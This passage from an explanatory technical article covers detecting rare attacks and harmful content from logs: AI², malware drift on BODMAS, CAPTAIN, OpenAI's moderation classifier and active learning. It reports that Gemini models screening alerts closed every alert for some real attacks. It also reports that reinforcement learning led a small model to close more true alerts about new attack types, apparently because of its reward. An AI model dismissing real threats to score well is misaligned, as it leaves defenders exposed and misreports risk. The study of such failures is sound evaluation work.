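Veeramachaneni and colleagues tested AI² on 3.6 billion log lines collected from a web platform over three months. They could link 318 reported attacks to individual users. Typical attacks on such platforms include account takeovers, purchases from new accounts opened with stolen credit cards, and abuse of promotional codes. In an account takeover, an attacker tries many stolen passwords, notes which ones work, and later buys things through those accounts.

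AI² scores users instead of log lines, and summarises each user's last 24 hours in 24 features. Kinds of feature include the number of successful logins, the number of locations, the shortest time from login to checkout, and whether an address check failed. Some features draw on other parts of the log. One example is the highest outlier score of any internet address the user connected from. AI² keeps running totals by minute and by hour, so it can compute a 24-hour feature from at most 83 stored records instead of 1,440.

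### Three outlier detectors and one score

The first detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which features vary together. Users who buy more items usually spend more money, for example. The detector rebuilds a user's features $x$ from only the $j$ strongest of these patterns, and repeats this for every $j$ up to the number of features $p$. If $r^{(j)}$ is the rebuilt version and $v_j$ the share of the total variation that the $j$ patterns explain, the outlier score is

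$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} v_j\,\lvert x - r^{(j)}\rvert$$

Because $v_j$ grows with $j$, the score is highest for users whom even many patterns describe badly, such as someone who spent a lot and bought nothing.

The second detector is a neural network that compresses the 24 features to 12 numbers, then to 6, and expands them again. It learns to reproduce most users' features accurately, and a user's score is the squared error of the reproduction. The third detector estimates how probable a user's combination of features is. It models the distribution of each feature separately, then combines them into a joint distribution with a function called a copula.

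These scores cannot be compared directly. The probability densities alone range from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-2}$, and lower values are more suspicious. AI² therefore takes the negative logarithm of the densities, fits a Weibull distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers) to each detector's scores, and replaces each score with the fraction of the distribution below it. The final score is the average of the three results. A user with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 averages 0.78 and ranks below a user with 0.85 from all three detectors. Averaging reduces false alarms from a single detector, but it also lowers the ranking of attacks that only one detector catches.

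### How the labels feed back

Each day, AI² shows analysts $k$ users: half are those with the highest outlier scores, and half are those that a random forest rates most likely to be attackers. The forest trains on all labels collected so far, so AI² uses only the outlier scores until it has some labels. Analysts mark each user as normal or as a particular type of attack. AI² then retrains the forest with the new labels, refits the outlier detectors to the day's data, and uses the updated models to choose the next day's users.

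Much of the earlier work on active learning showed people the cases the model was least certain about. AI² shows them the highest-scoring cases, so they investigate likely attacks as they label.

The results below compare AI² with the outlier detectors alone, starting without any labels. The 12-week recall figures combine the paper's weekly results.

| Users shown per day | False positive rate, week 12 | Recall over 12 weeks, outliers alone | Recall over 12 weeks, AI² | Recall in week 12, outliers alone | Recall in week 12, AI² |
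|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 9% | 22% | 3% | 34% |
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 45% | 5% | 63% |
| 200 | 4% | 22% | 60% | 8% | 87% |
| 500 | 11% | 45% | 76% | 29% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 71% | 86% | 74% | 95% |

When analysts reviewed 200 users a day, AI² was no better than the outlier detectors for the first three weeks. Its recall was 29% in the first four weeks, 61% in the next four and 79% in the last four, while that of the outlier detectors fell from 26% to 23% to 20%. AI² became clearly better in the fifth week, when analysts had labelled about 25 attacks. In simulations by Wheat and colleagues, the crossover came somewhat later, at around 40 labelled faults. Starting with 28 days of older labels helped AI² mainly in the early weeks. At 100 users a day, the older labels raised the number of attacks caught from 143 to 211 but barely improved the final classifier, whose AUROC was 0.946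 instead of 0.940.

The paper also reports a fivefold reduction in false positives, which comes from comparing AI² showing 200 users a day with the outlier detectors showing 1,000. When they show the same number of users, their false positive rates are practically the same, because that number determines the rate. Week 12 had 38 attacks, between five and six a day, so at least 194 of the 200 users shown each day had to be harmless. AI² reached a precision of 2.4%, when the maximum possible was 2.7%.

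MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, wrote in its announcement, *System predicts 85 percent of cyber-attacks using input from human experts*, that after a matter of days an analyst might have only 30 or 40 events a day to review. The paper contains no test of such a schedule. With 50 users a day to review from the start, AI² caught 22% of attacks over the 12 weeks.

Three features of the test make the results look better than they might be in real use. The false positive rates imply that it covered only about 2,500 to 4,400 users a day, although the platform had hundreds of thousands. At that size, attacks made up about 1 in 1,000 daily user records, and the full platform would have had far more harmless outliers that could fill the same 200 places. The paper also calls the 12 weeks a simulation and scores it against attacks already on record, so the "analyst" feedback probably came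 from those reports. Real analysts make mistakes, and Ndichu and colleagues describe how frequent false alerts lead them to skim alerts and suppress whole categories. Finally, unreported attacks counted as normal, both in training and in the recall figures.

### Why outliers and attacks are different sets

Some harmless users are extreme outliers, such as an office manager who orders forty phones in an afternoon. Attackers, however, have good reason to look ordinary. In the second stage of an account takeover, they generally use a separate internet address for each stolen account, so that the traffic from each address looks like a single customer's.

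In the weekly results, few attacks were among the top outliers. When AI² selects 200 users a day for analysts to review, it includes the top 100 outliers. In week 12, those outliers included 2 of the 38 attacks. AI² caught 33, so 31 of them came only from the forest. The outlier detectors found the first attacks that analysts labelled, and these were enough for the forest to find others that were not unusual.

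Analysts' labels can thus correct the ranking in both directions, moving harmless outliers down and ordinary-looking attacks up. However, analysts never see or label an attack that is neither an outlier nor similar to an earlier attack. Reserving half of the queue for outliers limits this problem but takes up much of the analysts' time, and in the last week they found only two attacks in those 700 places. Labels also can't help detect an attack that leaves the 24 features unchanged, the same problem as with the router attacks in the KDD data.

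The test of AI² supports the claim that it can start without labels, but not the broader conclusion by Veeramachaneni and colleagues that it learns to defend against unseen attacks. They don't report recall by attack type, so readers can't tell how well it detected a type that first appeared in week 9, for example.

### New malware families month by month

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how a fixed detector performs as new malware appears. The files come from *BODMAS*, a collection of dated files that Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues released for studying how malware changes. It contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, with the malware sorted into 581 families (*MeLeMaD*, 2025). Although these are files instead of log events, a security system can score a program this way whenever a log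 shows a computer running it for the first time.

Canale trained an ensemble of decision trees on the first three months, set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on the training data, and tested each later month separately. A second version retrained every month. Canale gives figures for six of the eleven test months:

| Month | AUROC, fixed | Malware from unseen families | Recall on unseen families, fixed | Recall on all malware, fixed | Recall on all malware, retrained | False positive rate, fixed | False positive rate, retrained |
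|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 0.9993 | 1.3% | 70% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Jan 2020 | 0.9995 | 1.8% | 78% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| Feb 2020 | 0.9986 | 2.3% | 75% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 11.9% | 96% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Jul 2020 | 0.9995 | 18.1% | 94% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| Sep 2020 | 0.9997 | 11.7% | 89% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

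The detector caught most files from unseen families, but did worse on them than on known families, where recall stayed between 97% and 99%. The lowest figures, from the first three months shown, are also the least certain, because they rest on only around 50 files a month (1.3% of an average month's roughly 4,000 malicious files). Unseen families accounted for a minority of the misses. In September 2020, the fixed detector missed 38 of every 1,000 malicious files, and only about 13 of them belonged to families absent from its training data. The rest were presumably newer versions of known families.

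The false positive rate drifted much more than the AUROC. In February, the threshold meant to give a 0.1% false positive rate gave 0.62%, while AUROC stayed at 0.9986. AUROC can change so little because moving 0.52% of harmless files lowers it by at most 0.0052, even if their scores go from below all the malware to above all of it. On the imaginary service, the same drift would raise the number of false alerts from 10,000 to 62,000 a day.

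Canale recommends monitoring the alert rate as well as the AUROC. Measuring the alert rate requires no labels, and when attacks are rare, it is almost the same as the false positive rate because nearly all alerts are false. However, a loss of recall would barely change it. If the example detector's recall fell from 90% to 50%, its 10,090 daily alerts would fall by only 40.

Monthly retraining improved recall in the later months. The fairest comparison is September, when the two versions had similar false positive rates and retraining cut misses from 38 to 5 per 1,000. In July, some of the gain may have come from the retrained version's higher false positive rate. In January, the false positive rate was still 0.34% with retraining, probably because that month's unfamiliar harmless files were not yet in the training data. Every file in the collection has a label, but a team that retrains on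 security logs will have far fewer labels.

### Attack types that nobody had prepared for

A new malware family can closely resemble an old one, whereas a new type of attack may leave entirely different records. Canale tested new types in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 kinds of log. Sixteen attack types existed when Canale tuned the detection rules, and ten more came later. The rules caught 85% of attacks of the first sixteen types but 22% of the later ones. A more elaborate detector, which adds up weak evidence across linked people, devices and services, caught 97% and 30%. Some of the later types might have been harder to detect even if the rules had been tuned on them. Kus and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the same attacks with and without them in the training data, and found equally large losses.

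Canale also tested whether a large language model could screen the alerts before analysts see them. Two versions of Google's Gemini each closed about 90% of the false alerts. But the stronger model also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, and the weaker model did so for 17. More than half of the alerts in this simulation were true. If only 1 in 10,000 were true, as in the operations centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 1 in 1,500 of the alerts that the stronger model left open would be true.

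A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, showed how training can make such losses worse. After ordinary training on labelled alerts without the ten later attack types, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those types. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions. The main rewards were 1 for closing a false alert, −1 for closing a true one, 0.5 for sending a true one to an analyst and 0 for sending a false one. If an alert has probability $p$ of being true, closing it has the higher expected reward when

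$$(1-p) - p > 0.5p$$

that is, when $p$ is below 0.4. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alerts should close an alert only when $p$ is below about 0.001. In all six runs, reinforcement learning made the model close more of the alerts about the new types, between 43% and 86%. Canale suggests that the reward caused this but could not test it directly. A second round of ordinary training instead reduced the share to 13%.

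The best complete system limited what its language model, Gemini, could decide. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on Gemini's decisions. Gemini lost none of these, but it lost four attacks in three further simulations. The system detected 113 of the 128 attacks of types its rules covered, but only 14 of the 81 attacks of new types. The other attacks of new types never produced an alert for Gemini or an analyst to read.

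### Learning only from harmless logs

Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, trained a detector, CAPTAIN, without using any attacks. Like DeepLog, it learns to predict what comes next in a normal log. But DeepLog predicts templates, while CAPTAIN uses a small language model to predict the raw text of each entry, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an entry with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and a context $c$ that condenses the preceding entries, the score is the perplexity:

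$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, c)\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of 1 in 50, it would be 50. CAPTAIN flags entries above a threshold.

The formula averages over the whole entry, so a single odd detail in a long entry can have little effect on the perplexity. In an entry of 200 tokens, lowering one token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 7%.

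CAPTAIN also smooths the scores by combining each entry's score with those of neighbouring entries, which raised the reported average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.93. Smoothing helps because attack entries in the test data come in long runs. It would not help detect an attack that left a single isolated entry. It also delays alerts, because each smoothed score depends on later entries.

The test data, called ATLAS, contain browser, network-name and Windows audit logs from ten simulated intrusions. Of the 3.2 million entries, 5.7% belong to attacks. Otsu and colleagues tested CAPTAIN on each intrusion after training it on harmless entries from the others. On nine of the ten, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.98. AIRTAG, an earlier detector that learns a boundary around normal entries, did worse on each of those nine. (The researchers found that a filter in AIRTAG's published code had been counting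 words in files that still contained the correct labels.)

Those AUROCs are low for log monitoring. If attack and benign scores were normally distributed with equal variance, even an AUROC of 0.98 would mean a recall of about 42% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

On the tenth intrusion, S2, CAPTAIN's AUROC was 0.25, so harmless entries usually scored as more suspicious than attacks. Otsu and colleagues reversed the score for this case and reported 0.75, but an operator without labels wouldn't know to reverse it. With 0.25, the average over the ten intrusions is 0.88 instead of 0.93.

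The cause was harmless activity that hardly occurred elsewhere. A few types of such activity made up more than half of the 419,412 entries in S2. One type, a notice of a change in audit policy, appeared 146,629 times in S2 but at most 77 times in each of the three logs used for training. Many of these entries also contained random-looking strings, which are hard for any language model to predict. A software update or a new logging setting could have the same effect on a real network.

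Otsu and colleagues suggest continual learning or a little human feedback as remedies, and AI² has a form of each. An analyst could read a few of the new entries of each type and label them harmless, and a classifier could learn from those labels. Outlier detectors refitted every day would also soon treat the new entries as normal because they are common, but they could do the same with an attack that produces a large share of the day's log.

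## OpenAI's moderation classifier, trained on its own production traffic

OpenAI built its text moderation classifier to detect hateful, violent and other undesired text in the prompts that customers send to its language models. Like AI², the classifier learned from labels on events that an earlier version of the model had helped to select. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of how a company built such a detector from its own logs. OpenAI has since replaced the classifier but still builds its moderation models in much the same way.

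In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% (one in 2,500) involved self-harm and 0.017% (about one in 5,900) contained hateful threats. Finding 100 examples by labelling prompts at random would take about 250,000 labels for self-harm and 590,000 for threats. Both categories are much more common than misuse on the imaginary service, but most alerts could still be false. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 26% on self-harm and 13% on threats.

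### Eight outputs

The classifier gives each text eight scores between 0 and 1. Five are for the broad categories of sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for the most severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. A text can belong to several categories, so a threat against an ethnic group should score high on both hate and threatening hate.

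Annotators labeled text with finer categories than the classifier outputs. These included subcategories for hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble undesired ones, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. A team that names these cases has to decide in advance how to label them. Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators.

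The classifier is a small GPT language model with its last layer replaced by eight small networks, one for each score. This worked better than a single network with eight outputs because the categories interfered with each other less. All eight networks take the same internal representation of the text as input, which keeps some of the benefit of merging, but each category still has its own threshold and recall.

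An operator who wants a single alert can flag any text that scores above at least one of the eight thresholds. But if each threshold wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, the combined false positive rate could be as high as 0.8%.

### How the loop chose what to label

Markov and colleagues first drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the classifier. They then selected texts for labelling by three routes:

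- The random route took texts regardless of score, so that part of the training data kept the same mix as the traffic.
- The high-score route drew at random from the texts above a threshold in each category.
- The uncertainty route took texts with a score close to 0.5 in some category.

The uncertainty route has a simple justification in logistic regression. If the model gives an event probability $p$, the information that its label adds about the weights is proportional to

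$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, so for two texts with the same features, the uncertain one would be worth 25 times as much. King and Zeng could discard most negatives for the same reason. But some texts score near 0.5 because they are ambiguous to people too, and their labels may be unreliable.

Selecting texts with high scores finds likely positives. It also finds harmless texts that the classifier currently gets wrong, which are useful as hard negatives.

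Before labelling, Markov and colleagues pooled the texts from the three routes and reweighted them by metadata, with sampling weights proportional to the square root of the sample count. If the metadata identified customers, for example, a customer who had sent 10,000 of the texts would get ten times as many places in the labelling queue as one who had sent 100, instead of a hundred times as many. This keeps a few large sources from filling the queue. Annotators labelled the selected texts, and the team trained the classifier on the enlarged dataset before the next round. They also changed the mix of routes over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

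### What the loop found

To test the loop, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 texts from production traffic, labelled about 2,000 of these, and added them to the training set. They ran the procedure once using the three routes to select texts and once using random selection alone. The table shows how much of the selected text belonged to each category.

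| Category | Random selection | Three routes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

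About 40% of the texts chosen by the three routes were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Over three rounds, the routes found roughly 110 self-harm texts with 6,000 labels. Random selection would have needed over 120,000 labels to find as many.

The highest ratio is the least certain because random selection found only two texts in that category, 0.03% of about 6,000, compared with about 40 found by the three routes. Given chance variation, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to over 100. The ratios for the common categories are much more certain, since random selection found around 90 sexual texts.

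Most positives in the scored traffic still went unlabelled. A pool of 500,000 texts would contain 200 to 450 self-harm texts, depending on which of the two measured rates is right, and people labelled about 37 of them per round. The classifier's ranking determines which positives people see, so active learning can miss whole kinds of positive. The random sample is too small to prevent this. Even if all 2,000 texts labelled in a round were chosen at random, the chance of including a kind of text that occurs once in 100,000 would be 2%.

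The extra positives improved the classifier. After three rounds, AUPRC had risen more in every category with the three routes than with random selection, and Markov and colleagues reported improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories. A tenfold rise is possible only from an AUPRC below 0.1, so it partly reflects how badly the first classifier did on production traffic. The experiment doesn't separate the contributions of the high-score and uncertainty routes, so a team can't use it to decide how to divide its labels between them.

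The validation set had about 5,500 texts from production traffic. If these were a random sample, they would include only two to five self-harm texts and one or two with threatening hate, far too few for a reliable AUPRC. If Markov and colleagues added extra positives, the scores are more reliable for comparing classifiers but overstate the precision operators would see on ordinary traffic.

### Synthetic text

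A loop that selects texts by score needs a first classifier, but public datasets had little text about self-harm or graphic violence to train one on. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, write synthetic examples, and they varied the texts by filling templates with random details. One prompt asked for a forum post about a friend's self-harm the previous week, with a teenage narrator and some spelling or grammar errors. The post had to include the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm". Avoiding the phrase is useful because a classifier trained only on texts that contain it could learn to look for just that phrase.

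This gave them enough data to train both a first classifier and the annotators. For subcategories that remained rare after several rounds of the loop, they showed the language model real undesired examples, asked it for similar texts and had annotators label the results. They report a clear improvement from these texts but don't quantify it.

Synthetic text also helped reduce false positives that the real examples had caused. Earlier versions of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" by itself as hateful with high confidence. They also flagged "all immigrants" by itself, which may be because 17 of the 21 examples containing that phrase in one public dataset were hateful. Texts with a "#" got high hate scores too, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

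To fix this, OpenAI wrote sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", in which the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The sentence is hateful only when the subject is a group of people. Neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough to predict the label, so the classifier has to learn the combination. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

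A larger, less carefully labelled batch of synthetic examples made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled data, and labelled them automatically, without human checks. If a prompt asked for undesired text, for instance, they counted the result as undesired. Some of these labels were wrong because a language model doesn't always write what the prompt asks for. Earlier studies had found benefits from such data, but mostly when they had few real labels. Markov and colleagues already had a large, high-quality dataset, and they suspect that noise in the synthetic data made the classifier worse.

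### Using public data before production labels exist

Public datasets can supply early training examples, but a classifier trained on them did poorly on OpenAI's traffic because of distribution shift. Texts in the traffic were longer than typical public examples, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, and many prompts included worked examples for the language model to imitate.

Different label definitions make this worse. On a public test set labelled with OpenAI's categories, the OpenAI classifier had an AUPRC of 0.80 on hateful content, compared with 0.69 for Perspective, an existing moderation tool from Jigsaw. On a Jigsaw dataset, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories, although OpenAI had trained on part of Jigsaw's data. Some of OpenAI's categories matched Jigsaw's only approximately.

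To make better use of the public examples, Markov and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training, which needs production texts but no labels for them. The classifier turns each text into a vector $z$. A second network, the critic, assigns a number $d(z)$ to each vector and learns to make the average number for public texts as different as possible from the average for production texts. The classifier learns to minimise

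$$L + \lambda\,\max_d\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}[d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{production}}[d(z)]\,\Big|$$

where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ was 0.01. The second term is large when the vectors reveal where a text came from. Features such as "looks like a tweet" therefore become costly, while features that occur equally in both sources cost nothing. A limit on the critic's weights prevents it from increasing the difference just by producing larger numbers.

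Markov and colleagues tested this with 100,000 unlabelled production texts and three training sets: the public data alone, the public data plus the 69,000 synthetic examples, and both of these plus 60,000 labelled production texts. The table gives the average AUPRC over three training runs. "Adversarial" means that training used the critic.

| Category | Public | Public, adversarial | With synthetic | With synthetic, adversarial | With production | With production, adversarial |
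|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
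| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

With only public labels, adversarial training improved the scores for every category and raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled production texts were available, it raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632 and slightly lowered the scores for three of the common categories, though graphic violence still gained 0.09.

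The benefits of the synthetic examples and adversarial training partly overlapped. Averaged over the eight categories, adding the synthetic examples raised AUPRC from 0.38 to 0.46 with ordinary training, but AUPRC stayed at 0.53 with adversarial training. For hateful content, AUPRC was lower with both methods than with the synthetic examples alone. A team that already uses one of these methods should test whether adding the other helps.

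Labelled production texts helped far more than either. With ordinary training, they raised the average score to 0.71 and the self-harm score from 0.086 to 0.621. The number of examples can't explain this, since the synthetic set was larger. If the active learning loop selected these 60,000 texts and found self-harm at the same rate as in its experiment, about 1,100 of them were on self-harm, compared with about 54 in a random sample of the same size.

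The critic may cause the small losses by also penalising some useful features. If hateful text is common in the public data and rare in the traffic, even a feature that detects hate perfectly will have different averages in the two sources. Markov and colleagues suggest more generally that the model failed to find a representation that works very well for both.

### An audit of twenty texts per category

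Labelling errors matter more when positives are rare. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts as self-harm. Among 10,000 random prompts, they would mark about ten harmless ones along with the four real ones, so most of the "positives" would be mistakes.

Auditing a random sample of labels would reveal few such problems, because an annotator who never marked anything as self-harm would still agree with a perfect auditor on 99.96% of prompts. For each category, Markov and colleagues had auditors check ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The first ten reveal harmless texts that annotators wrongly marked, and the second ten can reveal undesired texts that they missed. They then calculated the F1 score of the annotators' labels in each category, taking the auditors' labels as correct, which shows where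 annotators need more training.

Markov and colleagues say the second ten provide an estimate of recall. This is the annotators' recall, not the classifier's, and it covers only texts that the classifier scores highly. If auditors find that eight of those ten are undesired and annotators had marked six of the eight, recall on these texts is 75%. It would still be 75% if the traffic also had a thousand self-harm texts in slang that neither the annotators nor the classifier recognised, because none of them could appear in either group of ten.

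Ten texts are also too few to estimate the share of correct labels precisely. If nine of ten labels are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to nearly 100%. The audit can reveal that an annotator has badly misunderstood a category, but it can't distinguish 85% accuracy from 95%.

The team also used the classifier to look for mislabelled training examples. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. Auditors checked a random sample of the texts for which the model and the label disagreed. If over 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the texts with such disagreements. This method covers the whole training set, but it too misses errors that the labels and both models share.

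### Estimating recall from the unflagged log

An unbiased estimate of the classifier's recall has to include a random sample of the texts that it did not flag. Suppose a detector processes a million texts and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label all 1,000 and find 200 positives. They also label 10,000 texts drawn at random from the 999,000 unflagged ones and find two more positives. Each of these stands for 99.9 unflagged texts, so the estimated number of missed positives is

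$$\frac{2}{10{,}000}\times 999{,}000 \approx 200$$

and the estimated recall is $200/(200+200)$, or 50%.

The interval is very wide because it depends mainly on the two positives. When a count of rare events is 2, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. That corresponds to 24 to 722 missed positives and a recall of 22% to 89%. Even if reviewers had found no positives among the 10,000, there could still be about 300 in the unflagged log, by the rule of three ($3/n$), so they could claim only that recall was at least 40%.

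Labeling more texts narrows the interval slowly. If reviewers labeled 250,000 unflagged texts, they would expect to find 50 missed positives, and the interval would run from about 43% to 57%.

Reviewers can also sample some parts of the unflagged log more heavily than others, as long as they know the probability $p_i$ of drawing each text. They estimate the number of missed positives by summing $1/p_i$ over the positives they find. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged texts have borderline scores and contain 150 of the 200 missed positives. If reviewers label 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 990,000, they will find about 83 positives in the first group and probably none in the second. The estimate for the borderline texts is quite accurate, but the other group could still contain nearly 600 positives, so recall could be as low as 21%.

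The random route in OpenAI's loop suits this calculation because it includes both flagged and unflagged texts. For sexual content, 6,000 random texts would be enough for a useful estimate. If the classifier caught 80 of the 89 positives, the interval for recall would run from about 82% to 95%. For threatening hate, the same 6,000 texts contain only about two positives, which is far too few for a useful estimate of recall.

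### Moderation models since 2022

OpenAI's current general moderation model dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as a GPT-4o-based classifier for text and images that is more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. In 2022, only about 5% of the training texts were not in English.

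The training process has changed less than the model. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it still combines real data with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples. The number of categories has grown from 8 to 13. The additions include advice on illegal acts and a separate category for people who say they intend to harm themselves.

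On public test data, OpenAI reports an AUPRC of 0.83 for harassment and 0.82 for graphic violence, up from 0.62 and 0.61 for the 2022 classifier. The score for threatening hate barely changed, going from 0.73 to 0.71. The comparison is rough because some definitions have changed and the original categories did not include illegal advice, so at least part of the test data must have new labels. The 0.64 for threatening harassment is also not directly comparable with the 0.83 for harassment overall, because AUPRC depends on prevalence.

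Developers who use the model face a version of the threshold drift that Canale measured. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibration. It also notes that a refusal that discusses the harmful content can trigger an alert. Such refusals are hard negatives in a log of chatbot conversations, and an operator could count them separately when measuring false positives.

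In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a different kind of detector that anyone can download in two sizes. The models take a written policy along with the text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and give a decision. A developer can therefore change the policy without retraining, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the rules only from labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the models for new or changing harms and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. Measuring the models' recall still requires real examples of violations.

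OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on the test set released with the 2022 classifier, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5 at 79.8%. In a harder internal test, each model applied several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted only if every decision was correct. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while an internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner, which works in the same way, scored 52.2%. Individual decisions can be fairly accurate even when this score is low. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, 93% accuracy on each policy would give a score of 48%.

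OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text by reading a policy. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore first uses small classifiers with high recall to select relevant text, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Safety Reasoner can remove false alerts but can't recover anything the small classifiers missed. If the small classifiers catch 90% of positives and Safety Reasoner correctly judges 95% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%. Estimating the combined recall still requires a sample of the text that the small classifiers did not select.

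With GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations to detect cyber abuse, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI released a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Platforms had relied on a few tools to detect such images, with little public evidence of how well they worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the publication of evaluation results as a rare step in this field. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in early internal tests, the classifier reduced the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as OpenAI's existing system, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. These two results are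 nearly equivalent, because if true positives stay the same and alerts fall to 52% of their previous number, precision rises by a factor of $1/0.52$, or 1.9. Neither figure gives the classifier's recall, because images that both systems miss don't enter the comparison.

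## Finding the kinds of rare text that the first examples missed

OpenAI's three-route selection, like other forms of active learning, needs a first classifier that has already seen some positives. Random labelling finds too few when the class is rare, so teams usually search for the first examples with keywords, which find only the part of the class that uses those words. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of news coverage of contraception, where "the pill" is too ambiguous as a search term and "birth control", which looks precise, finds articles that lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

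A team can't correct this bias directly because it doesn't know which parts of the class are missing. Whether later rounds of labelling fill the gaps depends on the rule that selects the texts to label.

### Two rules for choosing the next texts

Least-confidence sampling uses only OpenAI's uncertainty route. After each round of training, people label the texts whose predicted probability of being positive is closest to 0.5.

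Suppose the first positives all contain one keyword, and the classifier gives positives without it a probability of 0.02. Every text with a probability between 0.02 and 0.98 is then ahead of them in the labeling queue. If there are 1,000 such texts and people label 100 per round, it could take ten rounds to reach the positives without the keyword, unless new labels change their scores first.

Discriminative active learning (DAL), which Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) introduced in *Discriminative Active Learning*, ignores these probabilities. It looks for texts unlike any that people have labelled. If nobody could tell the labelled texts from the unlabelled ones, the labelled set would already represent the whole pool. Silcock and Löwe implemented each round like this:

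1. Train the classifier, and take the vector that it computes for each text just before its final layer.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell from these vectors whether a text is labelled or unlabelled.
3. Select the five texts that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled.
4. Treat those five as labelled, train a new discriminator, and repeat until there are 100 texts.

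The fourth step prevents the batch from filling up with near-copies of one unusual text. By Bayes' rule, an ideal discriminator ranks texts by the ratio

$$\frac{u(x)}{l(x)}$$

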